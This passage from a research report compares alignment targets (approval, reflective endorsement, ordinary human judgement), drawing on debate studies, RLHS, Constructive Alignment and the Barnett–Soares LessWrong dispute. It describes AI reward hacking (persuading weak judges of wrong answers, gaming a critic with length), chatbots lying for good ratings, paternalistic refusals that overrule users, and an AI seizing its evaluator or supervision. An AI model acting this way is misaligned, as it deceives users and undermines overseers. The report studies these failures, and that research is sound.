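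Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a statistically significant change. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

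Weaker AI judges improved less reliably. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. This matters because developers would probably use AI judges for most of their training.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps AI judges. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so developers may not need long exchanges. With only five pairings, this explanation of when debate helps is tentative.

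Debate can also make training more robust. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy eventually fell. When a critic trained alongside the model, the judge stayed about as reliable as before.

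The best accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic achieved about 45% of the improvement that came from rewarding correct answers directly. But in early experiments it learned to win almost every time by writing very long critiques. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the critiques, which also stopped the critic from explaining complicated objections.

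Style can sway people's judgments too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Rhetorical devices such as jargon and extra length shifted their verdicts by about nine percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

More AI assistance doesn't always make human raters more accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that combining human ratings with an AI's ratings in a fact-checking task improved accuracy by about 3% over the AI alone. But giving raters everything the AI assistant had produced, including its ratings and confidence, made them less accurate.

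Most of these studies use questions with known answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for instance, used claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Nobody can score Ana's decision that way. Two AIs debating her message also wouldn't know her brother's side of the quarrel, though one could tell her she needs to hear it.

### A single action can still mislead

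MONA removes the reward for preparing a trick over several steps, but a model can write a flattering draft in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method can't fix sycophancy. It also doesn't remove the incentive to make the overseer believe that an action will turn out well. They suggest combining it with methods such as debate and keeping steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate.

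An approval-directed AI that searches through enough actions could likewise find one whose description persuades Ana even after long consideration. The AI has fewer opportunities to persuade her if she judges each action separately instead of approving a whole plan. She would also be safer if, with help, she were better at judging actions than the AI is at finding misleading ones, but that is hard to guarantee when the AI is much more capable than she is.

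Byrnes (2026), in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, adds a practical difficulty. A useful AI might consider billions or trillions of plans, far too many for a person to inspect, so it needs a learned stand-in for the overseer. The stand-in could then be overoptimized like any reward model.

Christiano replies that a rough idea of what people approve of is enough to avoid the worst actions, since nearly any model of Ana would predict that she would disapprove of being killed. He reports in a comment on a related Arbital essay that Yudkowsky disagrees. Yudkowsky worries that a model might learn that people approve of whatever maximizes some quantity, get the quantity wrong, and so predict that they would approve of something lethal. Christiano's argument is more convincing for familiar actions than for strange ones that a powerful AI might invent.

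Byrnes still thinks the idea may be worth saving, and compares it to human pride. Someone who admires an honest person may badly want her approval but refuse to lie to get it, because he imagines what she would think of the lie. This shows that a mind can judge its plans by another person's present standards instead of by the praise it expects later. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build an AI that does this reliably.

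### How long is long consideration?

The definition of approval refers to what the overseer would say after considering an action at length. This seems to bring back the problem with reflective endorsement, because Ana's answer could depend on which argument she thinks of first, her friend's or her aunt's.

Christiano shares part of this worry, because someone who thought for a very long time might come to care about different things, or even decide they were living in a simulation. He prefers something like a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, which leaves less time for the person's values to change. But it also gives Ana less chance to notice her mistakes, and an evening might not be enough for her anger to pass.

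Approval has one advantage here, because it concerns a smaller question than endorsement does. Ana's two possible selves disagree about whether she should leave the firm, but both might approve of an assistant that writes the draft and suggests she call her brother first. The assistant could then act without settling what she would ultimately endorse. This won't always work, because waiting can settle the question.

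### What the overseer can't understand

An approval-directed AI takes an action only if it looks good to both the AI and the overseer, so the less capable of the two limits how well the AI performs. Byrnes gives the example of an AI inventing futuristic nanotechnology. Its plans might involve concepts that the overseer has never heard of, and a model of her present judgement couldn't evaluate them.

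Christiano's answer is to improve the overseer and the AI together. A person would begin with a simple AI, use it to help her judge a slightly better one, and continue from there. She would have to recognise each improvement when she saw it. Byrnes doesn't expect the methods Christiano later proposed for this to produce very powerful systems. If he is right, a developer who uses approval in this way could fall behind competitors who reward results. The disadvantage should be smaller in work that people can check, such as programming, than in long-term strategy.

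Christiano wants people to stay in charge while they work out what they value, and approval is a way to achieve that. This doesn't mean that whatever people approve of is good. An approval-directed assistant would therefore give Ana's brother only as much weight as Ana does. If she thought about the draft all evening and still wanted to keep the cruel line about their father, the assistant would leave it in.

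## Attempts to aim at reflective endorsement

Ana might think about the cruel line all evening, keep it, and still wish a month later that she had cut it. An assistant that goes by her approval tonight can't take that later judgement into account. Researchers and companies have tried to address this by showing evaluators an answer's consequences, questioning people about their reasons, limiting how far an AI may change what someone wants, and giving a model written instructions to consider what users would endorse.

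### Rating advice after seeing what it led to

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in the shop has it. If the shop's chatbot tells her so, she leaves without one. If it falsely tells her that one has 8K, she buys it and gives the chatbot a good rating, because she hasn't switched the television on yet. Anyone who rates advice immediately has to predict its results, and the advice itself influences that prediction.

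Let a suitable purchase be worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. A customer who is 90% sure that the chatbot is right expects buying to be worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

The honest answer is worth 0 to her and the lie is worth −1, but her immediate rating favours the lie because it raises her expectations of the television. Training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for raising those expectations, whether or not the television meets them.

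*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing evaluators the outcome of a chatbot's advice before they rate it. Waiting for real people to suffer from bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical, so a language model simulates what the user does and what happens next. The simulator doesn't see what the chatbot told the user, so even if it is wrong about a product such as a television, the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating its merits.

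They trained small Meta models to give advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see every feature of three products, but the user had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two conversations had served the user better. This produced 10,000 training comparisons for each task without human labels.

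The researchers also calculated a "true utility" for each user. It was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $800 would score 0.8. Training the chatbot on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered true utility below zero, so users would have done better to buy nothing. Training it on hindsight ratings raised both.

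Each of 200 people tried one of two shopping chatbots. They rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement they had been given, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
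| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the top row would think the chatbots equally good. People's immediate ratings also correlated with how good their purchases were when they used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not significantly when they used the other. So immediate approval can become useful evidence again when training doesn't reward the chatbot for inflating it.

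Liang and colleagues (*Findings of ACL*, July 2026) also report benefits outside shopping. Sycophancy improved slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

In terms of the approval function, hindsight changes what evaluators see and when they judge, but they still only react to a result. Nobody asked the shoppers to consider whether 8K mattered. Those who bought nothing received no further information, so a shopper whom the chatbot had wrongly put off a suitable television would have had no reason to regret not buying it. Simulation does have one advantage over asking real users later, which is that it can reveal a falsehood they would never have discovered.

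Ana's case is harder to simulate because her brother's reply can't be looked up in a table of product features. The method's mathematics also assumes that the user's wants stay the same throughout, so the method doesn't protect against the assistant that spends a week on Ana's grievances.

### Asking people for their reasons

Hindsight gives people facts they lacked, but they may also be unsure what they care about. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had people talk with a language model to help them work this out. In their larger study, 21 participants judged whether a character in a simple game was behaving respectfully. The character picked apples on a grid divided into four orchards, three of which belonged to others.

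Each participant saw a few varied episodes and explained her verdicts. The model then predicted which criteria she was using and suggested others. For example, it might predict that she cared only about trespassing, and suggest that it could also matter whether the character cleared up garbage. She said which criteria mattered to her and why, and could revise her answers. Next, the system showed her the episode for which its prediction of her verdict was least certain. The whole conversation then served as instructions for a model that predicted her verdicts on new episodes.

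A second study, with nine participants, used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. The table shows how often each method predicted a participant's verdicts; guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The figures for the game weight respectful and disrespectful episodes equally.

| Method | Respect in the game | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model given the reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
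| Language model given examples and explanations, without the reflective questions | 59% | 53% |
| Small network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Participants meant different things by respect. They used 12 criteria in total, only one pair used the same set, and a network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing. Questioning each person in a conversation helped here, and it needed only four examples per person. People agreed more about the car, and plain labels worked better there. Thirty labels would also take less time, about seven minutes at the participants' pace, compared with over 18 for the conversation. However, participants labelled after the conversation, which may have made them faster.

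The order of these steps also makes the gain from reflection harder to interpret. The model's suggestions changed some people's criteria, and people gave all the test labels afterwards. So the transcript may have predicted the labels partly because it contained ideas the model had just given those people. Researchers could check this by giving people different suggestions, or by asking for the labels again a few weeks later.

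This comes closer to reflective endorsement than hindsight ratings do, because participants examined their own standards. But they spent only about 15 minutes on scenarios that had no consequences for them, and they heard from an old model, GPT-3.5, rather than anyone with a stake in the answer.

### A later self who doesn't object

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the fact that an AI can change what people want. In their proposal, the AI tries to increase its estimate of a person's well-being but has to respect several constraints. One of them concerns reflective endorsement:

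D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is what the person wants at the end of it, and D measures how dissatisfied she then is with τ compared with readily available alternatives. The designer chooses the tolerance, ε. An AI that obeys this constraint can't lead Ana into something her later self will firmly reject.

If a constraint depends only on what a person thinks afterwards, an AI can satisfy it by changing her mind. The assistant that reminds Ana of old grievances all week would satisfy such a constraint, because by the end she is glad she left the firm and D is close to zero.

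Kanwal and Tran have a separate constraint, bounded influence, for this problem. It compares what Ana wants on each day with what she would have wanted under some baseline, such as having no assistant. If Δₜ is the distance between the two on day t, then

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T ≤ B

where B is a budget for influence. The daily distances also have a limit of their own.

Suppose Ana's wish to leave the firm is 6 out of 10 tonight. Without the reminders it would fall by half a point a day, but with them it rises by half a point a day. The distance between the two is then 1 on the first day, 2 on the second and so on. With a budget of 10, the assistant would break the constraint on the fifth day, when the total distance reaches 15.

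The same limit can also stop good help, because the constraint measures how much the assistant has changed Ana, and a good conversation can change someone more than a manipulative one. Suppose the assistant instead persuades Ana to phone her brother, and their talk lowers her wish to leave to 1, where it stays. The first three daily distances are then 4.5, 4 and 3.5, so the total passes 10 on the third day, two days earlier than with the grievances.

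A different baseline could fix this example. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an educational system might be a human tutor, and for Ana it might be a good friend who would have told her to call anyway. But whoever picks the baseline largely decides which influences on Ana are acceptable. The same difficulty arises in deciding which ways of reflecting are "reasonable" in the formula for E(x).

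Another of their constraints forbids an AI from making a person's factual beliefs less accurate. That constraint wouldn't help here if the grievances were all true. The proposal is theoretical and leaves open how to measure any of these quantities in a real person.

### Telling the model in writing

Companies can also instruct a model to consider what people would endorse. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to help people by considering what they ask for, the goals behind the request, their right to make decisions about their own lives, and their long-term flourishing. It distinguishes this from naive obedience or pleasing the user. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid flattery and to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is.

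One sentence explicitly makes reflective endorsement the target: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it, but the situation is different if she has told Claude she wants to improve her skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

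In these examples, the user has given Claude some evidence of what she would endorse. Often Claude will have little such evidence and will have to use whatever concept of endorsement it learned from text and ratings. If that concept actually tracked what people enjoy, Claude could apply the sentence sincerely and still encourage reliance that people later regret.

Anthropic gives Claude more definite guidance by adding that people often see flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, and moralizing as disrespectful. Claude can apply these general judgements without predicting what one person would conclude on reflection. But because they describe what usually goes wrong, Claude can't use them to determine whether Ana is an exception.

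In the February 2025 version of its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI told assistants not to agree to everything and allowed them to push back politely when a request ran counter to the user's best interests. Best interests are a different target from endorsement, since Ana might never agree with the assistant about what is good for her. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI revises the Spec as it learns about users' needs and preferences and receives feedback. This helps OpenAI correct mistakes, although feedback can also reflect how much people like being agreed with.

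OpenAI had already published that wording when it released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, so a written rule isn't enough if training rewards the opposite. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Anthropic's study of disempowerment used conversations from the month before the constitution's date, so it can't show whether the sentence about reliance has had any effect.

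### What 1,000 Americans preferred

*Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* reports a survey, run before ChatGPT came out, about who or what should determine an AI's instructions. The 1,000 participants, all from the United States, read about an extremely capable AI that was neither good nor evil and simply carried out its instructions well. It was a personal assistant, a government adviser or a robot employee. Participants considered five options:

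- whatever the company that made the AI wants
- the values of the people using it
- what a wide range of people say they prefer
- what the AI believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think
- whatever action the AI believes will have the best outcome for society

The best outcome for society came first overall and did well in every setting. Users' own values did well except when the AI advised a government, and the company's wishes came last. Giving users a very long time to think, the option closest to reflective endorsement, scored about the same as asking a wide range of people.

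This suggests that the idea of reflection makes sense to the public, but the most popular option leaves the judgement to the AI and doesn't depend on what any user would endorse. "The best outcome for society" is also hard to object to until someone says what it is.

Earlier surveys in the series give more reason for caution. On average, participants expected every method of settling moral disagreements, from democracy to thinking for a long time, to arrive at their existing view. Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022), in an earlier survey with the same title, found that support weakened when the decision-makers held opposite moral or political beliefs. In a follow-up, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found that people agreed much less with a method when a smart, benevolent AI made the decisions than when a smart, benevolent human did. It is unclear how this fits with the later survey, where the option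 that gave the AI the most discretion ranked first.

### Few labels, and an AI that supplies them

Considered judgements take a long time to collect. Raters in *PERSONAJUDGE* typically took 48 seconds per judgement, a pace at which 10,000 judgements take about 130 hours. If each took 16 minutes, like the conversations about respect, they would take about 2,700 hours, not counting the wait to see how a decision turns out.

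Liang and colleagues avoid this cost by having a model supply the labels, but such labels can't show how well the model predicts people. A developer with a small budget could check the model against human labels, for instance by contacting a few hundred users one month after they acted on advice and comparing their answers with the model's predictions.

The AI may also take part in the reflection, since someone wondering whether she relies on Claude too much may well ask Claude. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* warns that people who talk with AI systems at length can enter feedback loops that keep validating their views, and argues that flattery changes the user. After months of agreement from the assistant, Ana might sincerely endorse her reliance on it, which would then count as acceptable under Anthropic's sentence. In the study of respect, a few suggestions were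 enough to change some people's criteria, although nobody was trying to persuade them. Ana would have more reason to trust her conclusion if she had also talked to people who disagree with the assistant.

### Overruling someone in her own name

If an assistant refuses Ana's request on the grounds that she wouldn't endorse it on reflection, she can hardly prove the assistant wrong, because it can treat her objection as a sign that she hasn't thought enough yet. If the assistant aims at her approval instead, she can settle the matter by saying no. Appeals to an idealised self can therefore allow paternalism, and Enoch's doubts about why such a self should have authority seem more pressing when a company's model decides what that self would want.

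The risk depends on what the assistant does with its prediction. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people who ask for a message like Ana's would come to regret it. An assistant that refused them all would overrule 30 people who would have stood by their decision. If it wrote the message and mentioned a good reason to wait, those 30 would lose a minute, and many of the other 70 might reconsider. A fairly uncertain guess about what someone would endorse can justify advice, but a refusal would require much more certainty.

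Anthropic takes a similar position on matters within a user's own life, where Claude can voice concerns but should respect her wishes. But Kanwal and Tran think intervening may be necessary to preserve someone's agency when her preferences already reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. That may sometimes be true, but people who want to control others could easily make the same claim.

An assistant can also have reasons to refuse that don't depend on what Ana would endorse on reflection. If she asked it to write threats against her brother, the harm to him would be reason enough to refuse, even if she would endorse the threats for the rest of her life.

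### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats informed preferences as a partial solution. They work when people change their minds because they have learned something or reasoned better. But people's values also drift, or change because they chose a new way of life or adapted to oppressive or addictive surroundings. In these cases, their later preferences aren't better informed than their earlier ones, so there is no obvious reason to follow them.

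The paper proposes that an AI should instead meet standards suited to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A narrow system would follow standards specific to its task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. The paper argues that RLHF already does something like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. These are judgements about good assistance, not about what the raters want for their own lives.

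On this account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person values. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people's values. If she wants to hurt someone out of anger, it might try to talk her out of it, and if she asks it to harm someone directly, it might refuse.

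This gives an assistant a good deal of guidance about Ana. It could make sure she hears both her friend's argument and her aunt's, point out what the cruel line would do to her brother, and leave the decision about the firm to her. As with approval, it could do all this without deciding which Ana is right. The standards could also apply to millions of users, so people could reasonably spend months discussing them.

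Reflective endorsement still matters when people choose the standards. *Beyond Preferences* discusses a rule that would let copyright holders veto the use of their work, and one justification it offers is that everyone would prefer the rule on reflection, once they understood its costs and benefits. Gabriel's fair principles depend on similar agreement. What an individual would endorse on reflection also still matters to some extent. *Beyond Preferences* describes the angry person as acting against her "better nature", and an assistant that tries to dissuade her needs some idea of what that nature is.

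Developers would also have to check whether a model meets the standards. If they use raters who spend under a minute on each answer, the raters may mistake a reply that flatters Ana for a kind and supportive one.

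## Whether ordinary human judgement is a good enough target

Most people have never worked out what they would endorse after ideal reflection, but they can usually tell a good outcome from a terrible one. If a model could do this about as well as an ordinary person, developers might not need to aim at anything more demanding. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, started a long dispute about this.

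### A function that people can question

Barnett addressed the post to Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that making advanced AI safe is extremely hard. He asked whether GPT-4 should make them more optimistic.

Barnett's argument separates understanding human values from making them available for use. A model could understand what people value and still give false answers about it, or none. If people can ask a model about any outcome and get a reliable verdict, they have something close to a function that rates outcomes, which another system could use as its goal. Barnett claimed that GPT-4 was on its way to providing such a function, with about the accuracy of an average person. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes, or that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand human values. Many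 readers misread him on the second point, which a year later he blamed partly on his own careless wording.

Barnett's evidence that MIRI had expected this step to be hard includes a 2017 talk by Soares. In it, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail badly at such a task.

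When he restated his argument a year later, he relied more on the fact that language models usually do what users mean. This is different evidence from good answers to moral questions, because an assistant could understand exactly what Ana wants in her message and still be wrong about whether sending it would be good.

A model also evaluates a description of an outcome, not the outcome itself. Even a function that matched human judgement perfectly would probably rate Ana's message favourably if someone described it as "setting clear boundaries with a relative".

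### Two meanings of "human values"

One commenter on the post thought the two sides were talking past each other because they meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most commenters meant what people say when asked about their values or what they would do in various situations. MIRI meant the values people would reach through idealised deliberation, as in coherent extrapolated volition. The commenter wasn't sure the second meaning is coherent.

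In this report's terms, MIRI's meaning is a form of reflective endorsement. Barnett's covers stated preferences and, when people judge a particular outcome, something close to approval on inspection. The commenter thought that GPT-4, or a person picked at random, could supply values in Barnett's sense, but that values in MIRI's sense would require new moral ideas, which are about as hard to produce as original science and far beyond GPT-4. Later models are much more capable, so the point about GPT-4 is out of date. But even a model that can produce new moral ideas might not produce the ones that people would arrive at.

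*Human Values ≠ Goodness* argues that what people call "goodness" differs from what they mean by "human values". If so, a model could rank outcomes differently when asked which are good than when asked which people value. *The ambiguity of human values is a feature not a bug* defends "human values" as a placeholder that researchers can fill in as they learn more about the mind. That seems reasonable for research, but a placeholder makes it hard to say whether GPT-4 has met the target.

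### What a limited task needs

Barnett agreed that MIRI's full ambition required something like coherent extrapolated volition. But he pointed out that Yudkowsky had advised against trying to build an AI with that goal first. Yudkowsky recommended starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing patients. An Arbital page on such systems says that this approach might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", because the AI needs to know much less about what people value.

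On Arbital's account, such an AI must recognise outcomes in which it has done the task, find a plan that achieves one without bad side effects, and let the user check that the plan is acceptable. GPT-4's good sense is evidence of progress on recognising success and, to some extent, on avoiding side effects. It is much less informative about whether users can check a plan, which the students who tested programs for Wen and colleagues often failed to do. Arbital's account was also meant for tasks that would change the world, and good performance on everyday requests may not carry over to them.

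Barnett also argued that MIRI had not demanded perfection. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he is talking only about an AI that doesn't kill everyone, not one with perfect goals. Any ordinary person can see that killing everyone is bad, and GPT-4 can also identify it as bad.

A commenter who tried to reconstruct MIRI's view replied that avoiding immediate disaster isn't enough. A system slightly more capable than people would help to build its successors, and these would also have to be safe. If each system had a 95% chance of producing a safe successor, the chance of ten safe successors in a row would be only about 60%. The objection is weaker if people can check each system and fix a bad one before it builds the next.

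### Answers and the way people reach them

Barnett asked Soares whether ordinary people could single out "concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for". Soares said they couldn't, at least not directly or in a form that a superintelligent optimizer could use. Barnett replied that this would mean either nobody can or only extraordinary people can. He found it silly to think that ordinary people couldn't do it even by deliberating in groups.

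Soares said sufficiently careful people can do it indirectly, by pointing to the process that would find the answer instead of stating it themselves. He thinks very few people have an explicit concept of what the long-term future should be like. The information lies in how they reflect, argue and resolve conflicts between their own wishes, so asking Ana tonight what a good life would be ten years from now wouldn't reveal most of it.

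On this view, people's judgement can be good enough as a process even though their current answers are not. Barnett had suggested that a future model could also use indirect methods. Soares replied that it matters whose reflection the pointer leads to. A model's imitation of a person might do philosophy in a slightly flawed way, and those small flaws could grow into large differences in its conclusions. If it slightly underrated how much losses hurt, that would hardly matter for one question about Ana's message. But if every conclusion shaped which questions it considered next, it could eventually reach very different conclusions from the ones she would reach.

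Soares thought GPT-4's moral answers gave little reason for optimism, because he hadn't expected models to find such questions especially hard. He recalled predicting this in late 2021 or early 2022, in a conversation with people from an AI company. He also considers choosing the right values a fairly small part of the problem, and roughly estimates that getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all is at least 80% of it. So even if Barnett were completely right about ordinary judgement, Soares would have reason to be only a little more optimistic.

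### Whether upbringing changes wants or only words

In a related exchange on LessWrong, an essayist who had argued that alignment is difficult conceded that if "human values" means what people would say about their values, training a model to predict those statements is reasonable. But the essayist thought this would miss the goals that drive people's actions. People who act on such goals would have reason to keep an AI that optimizes for their approval from controlling the future.

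The essayist assumes that the brain contains one or more systems that choose actions by predicting how well the results will serve their goals. On this view, evolution supplies many of those goals, and children separately learn what they are supposed to say about values. Upbringing also affects the goals, but less than it affects what people say, because goals are harder to fake. The essayist therefore suggested inferring people's goals from how they plan, instead of just predicting their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this inference needs assumptions that behaviour can't supply.

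A commenter objected that what people learn growing up strongly shapes their actual goals, rather than mainly teaching them to fake values. The commenter also thought LessWrong's writers had overestimated how much evolution builds in.

Suppose Ana says that family comes before business because her parents always said so. On the essayist's account, she may be repeating a phrase she learned, while she really wants to run her own firm. On the commenter's account, her upbringing may have made her want to be loyal to her brother. We could get some evidence by seeing whether she stays loyal when it requires a sacrifice and nobody is watching. Someone who grew up with a religious rule about food may keep it when alone and hungry, which suggests that the rule has become more than a way of talking. But people also drop many principles they profess once keeping them means giving something up, so the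 essayist is probably right about some cases.

If the commenter is right, ordinary statements are better evidence of what people want, which supports Barnett's case. But the commenter also doubts that people's values are very similar. Goals that depend heavily on upbringing will differ between societies and families, so it is less clear whose judgement a single function for "human values" should match.

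### Accuracy, optimization and correction

The participants often treat three questions as one: how accurate the function has to be, how hard an AI will optimize it, and whether people can correct the AI when it goes wrong. The table shows the answers each position needs to support its conclusion.

| Position | Accuracy needed | Strength of optimization | Correction by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett: ordinary judgement is good enough for limited tasks | about that of an average person | moderate enough that ordinary mistakes stay ordinary | possible, because people and their tools can still evaluate what the AI does |
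| Soares: people's direct answers are not a safe goal | high even for outcomes nobody has imagined | extreme, by an AI that plans far ahead | too late or too unreliable to fix a wrong goal |
| The essayist: predicted statements miss what people want | high enough to capture goals that people don't state | strong enough to give the AI control over the future | not possible once the AI has that control |
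| The commenter on upbringing: learned values are real values | statements have to match wants reasonably well | no particular answer | no particular answer |

Better accuracy doesn't always make up for a stronger search. Suppose a function overrates 1 plan in 100, and overrated plans always get the highest scores. An assistant that considers a single plan will choose a bad one 1% of the time, or 0.1% after its user notices and reverses nine in ten of these mistakes. An AI that searches 1,000 plans will almost certainly choose a bad one. Even if the function were ten times more accurate, overrating only 1 plan in 1,000, that AI would still choose a bad plan about 63% of the time. Barnett and Soares could therefore both be right about the same function, because Barnett has in mind the assistant and Soares has in mind the AI that searches.

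In a 2024 comment thread on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Barnett argued that a reliable value function would make alignment easier. An AI would only have to care about that function, which is simple to refer to even if human values are complex. Yudkowsky agreed that a perfect evaluator might simplify some approaches, but said nobody knows how to make an AI care about a particular thing we choose. He added that the function has to exist physically somewhere, so an AI could seize control of it, like the robot that presses the button in his strawberry example.

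Barnett replied that he expects supervisors to stay in control almost always. He thinks evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, and that tools without goals of their own can help people monitor an AI. The evidence described earlier is mixed. Debate and critics helped judges in some experiments, but none involved an AI able to take over its own supervision.

Another participant in that thread questioned how much the complexity of values matters. An AI that acquired its goal by chance would be very unlikely to get even a simple goal that people had chosen in advance. A goal that takes 50 bits to describe would come up about once in a quadrillion tries. Models already compute complicated functions, including rough versions of human value, so the remaining difficulty would be making such a function the AI's goal. This argument supports Barnett's narrow claim and shows why Yudkowsky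 can accept much of it without becoming optimistic.

Correction might also come from institutions. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects that even AIs with the wrong goals would mostly seek legal rights, get jobs and trade with people, instead of trying to seize power. If he is right, errors in a value function would do much less harm. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that an AI that cooperates in the 95% of situations where cooperation serves its interests won't necessarily cooperate in the other 5%, a point he has debated with Barnett. A capable AI might find or create situations where cooperation doesn't serve its interests, for instance by gaining enough power that it no longer needs to trade.

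Byrnes also expects the problem of the literal-minded genie to return. He thinks today's language models have common sense mostly because they learned to imitate human text, and that a future kind of AI will get its desires from a reward function written in code. Developers could try to use a language model's verdicts as the reward, much as they already use AI judges, but the AI would then be optimizing to exploit the judge's mistakes. Still, Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, and he lists how narrow the target is as one of their main disagreements.

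He illustrates the role of imitation with a hard mathematical proof, using numbers he admits are somewhat made up. In his example, pretraining raises the chance of a correct answer from 1 in 10⁵⁰ to 1 in 1,000, and all later training raises it to 30%. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement. If training on reward comes to account for much more of what AI systems can do, GPT-4's ordinary good sense will be weaker evidence of how those systems will behave.
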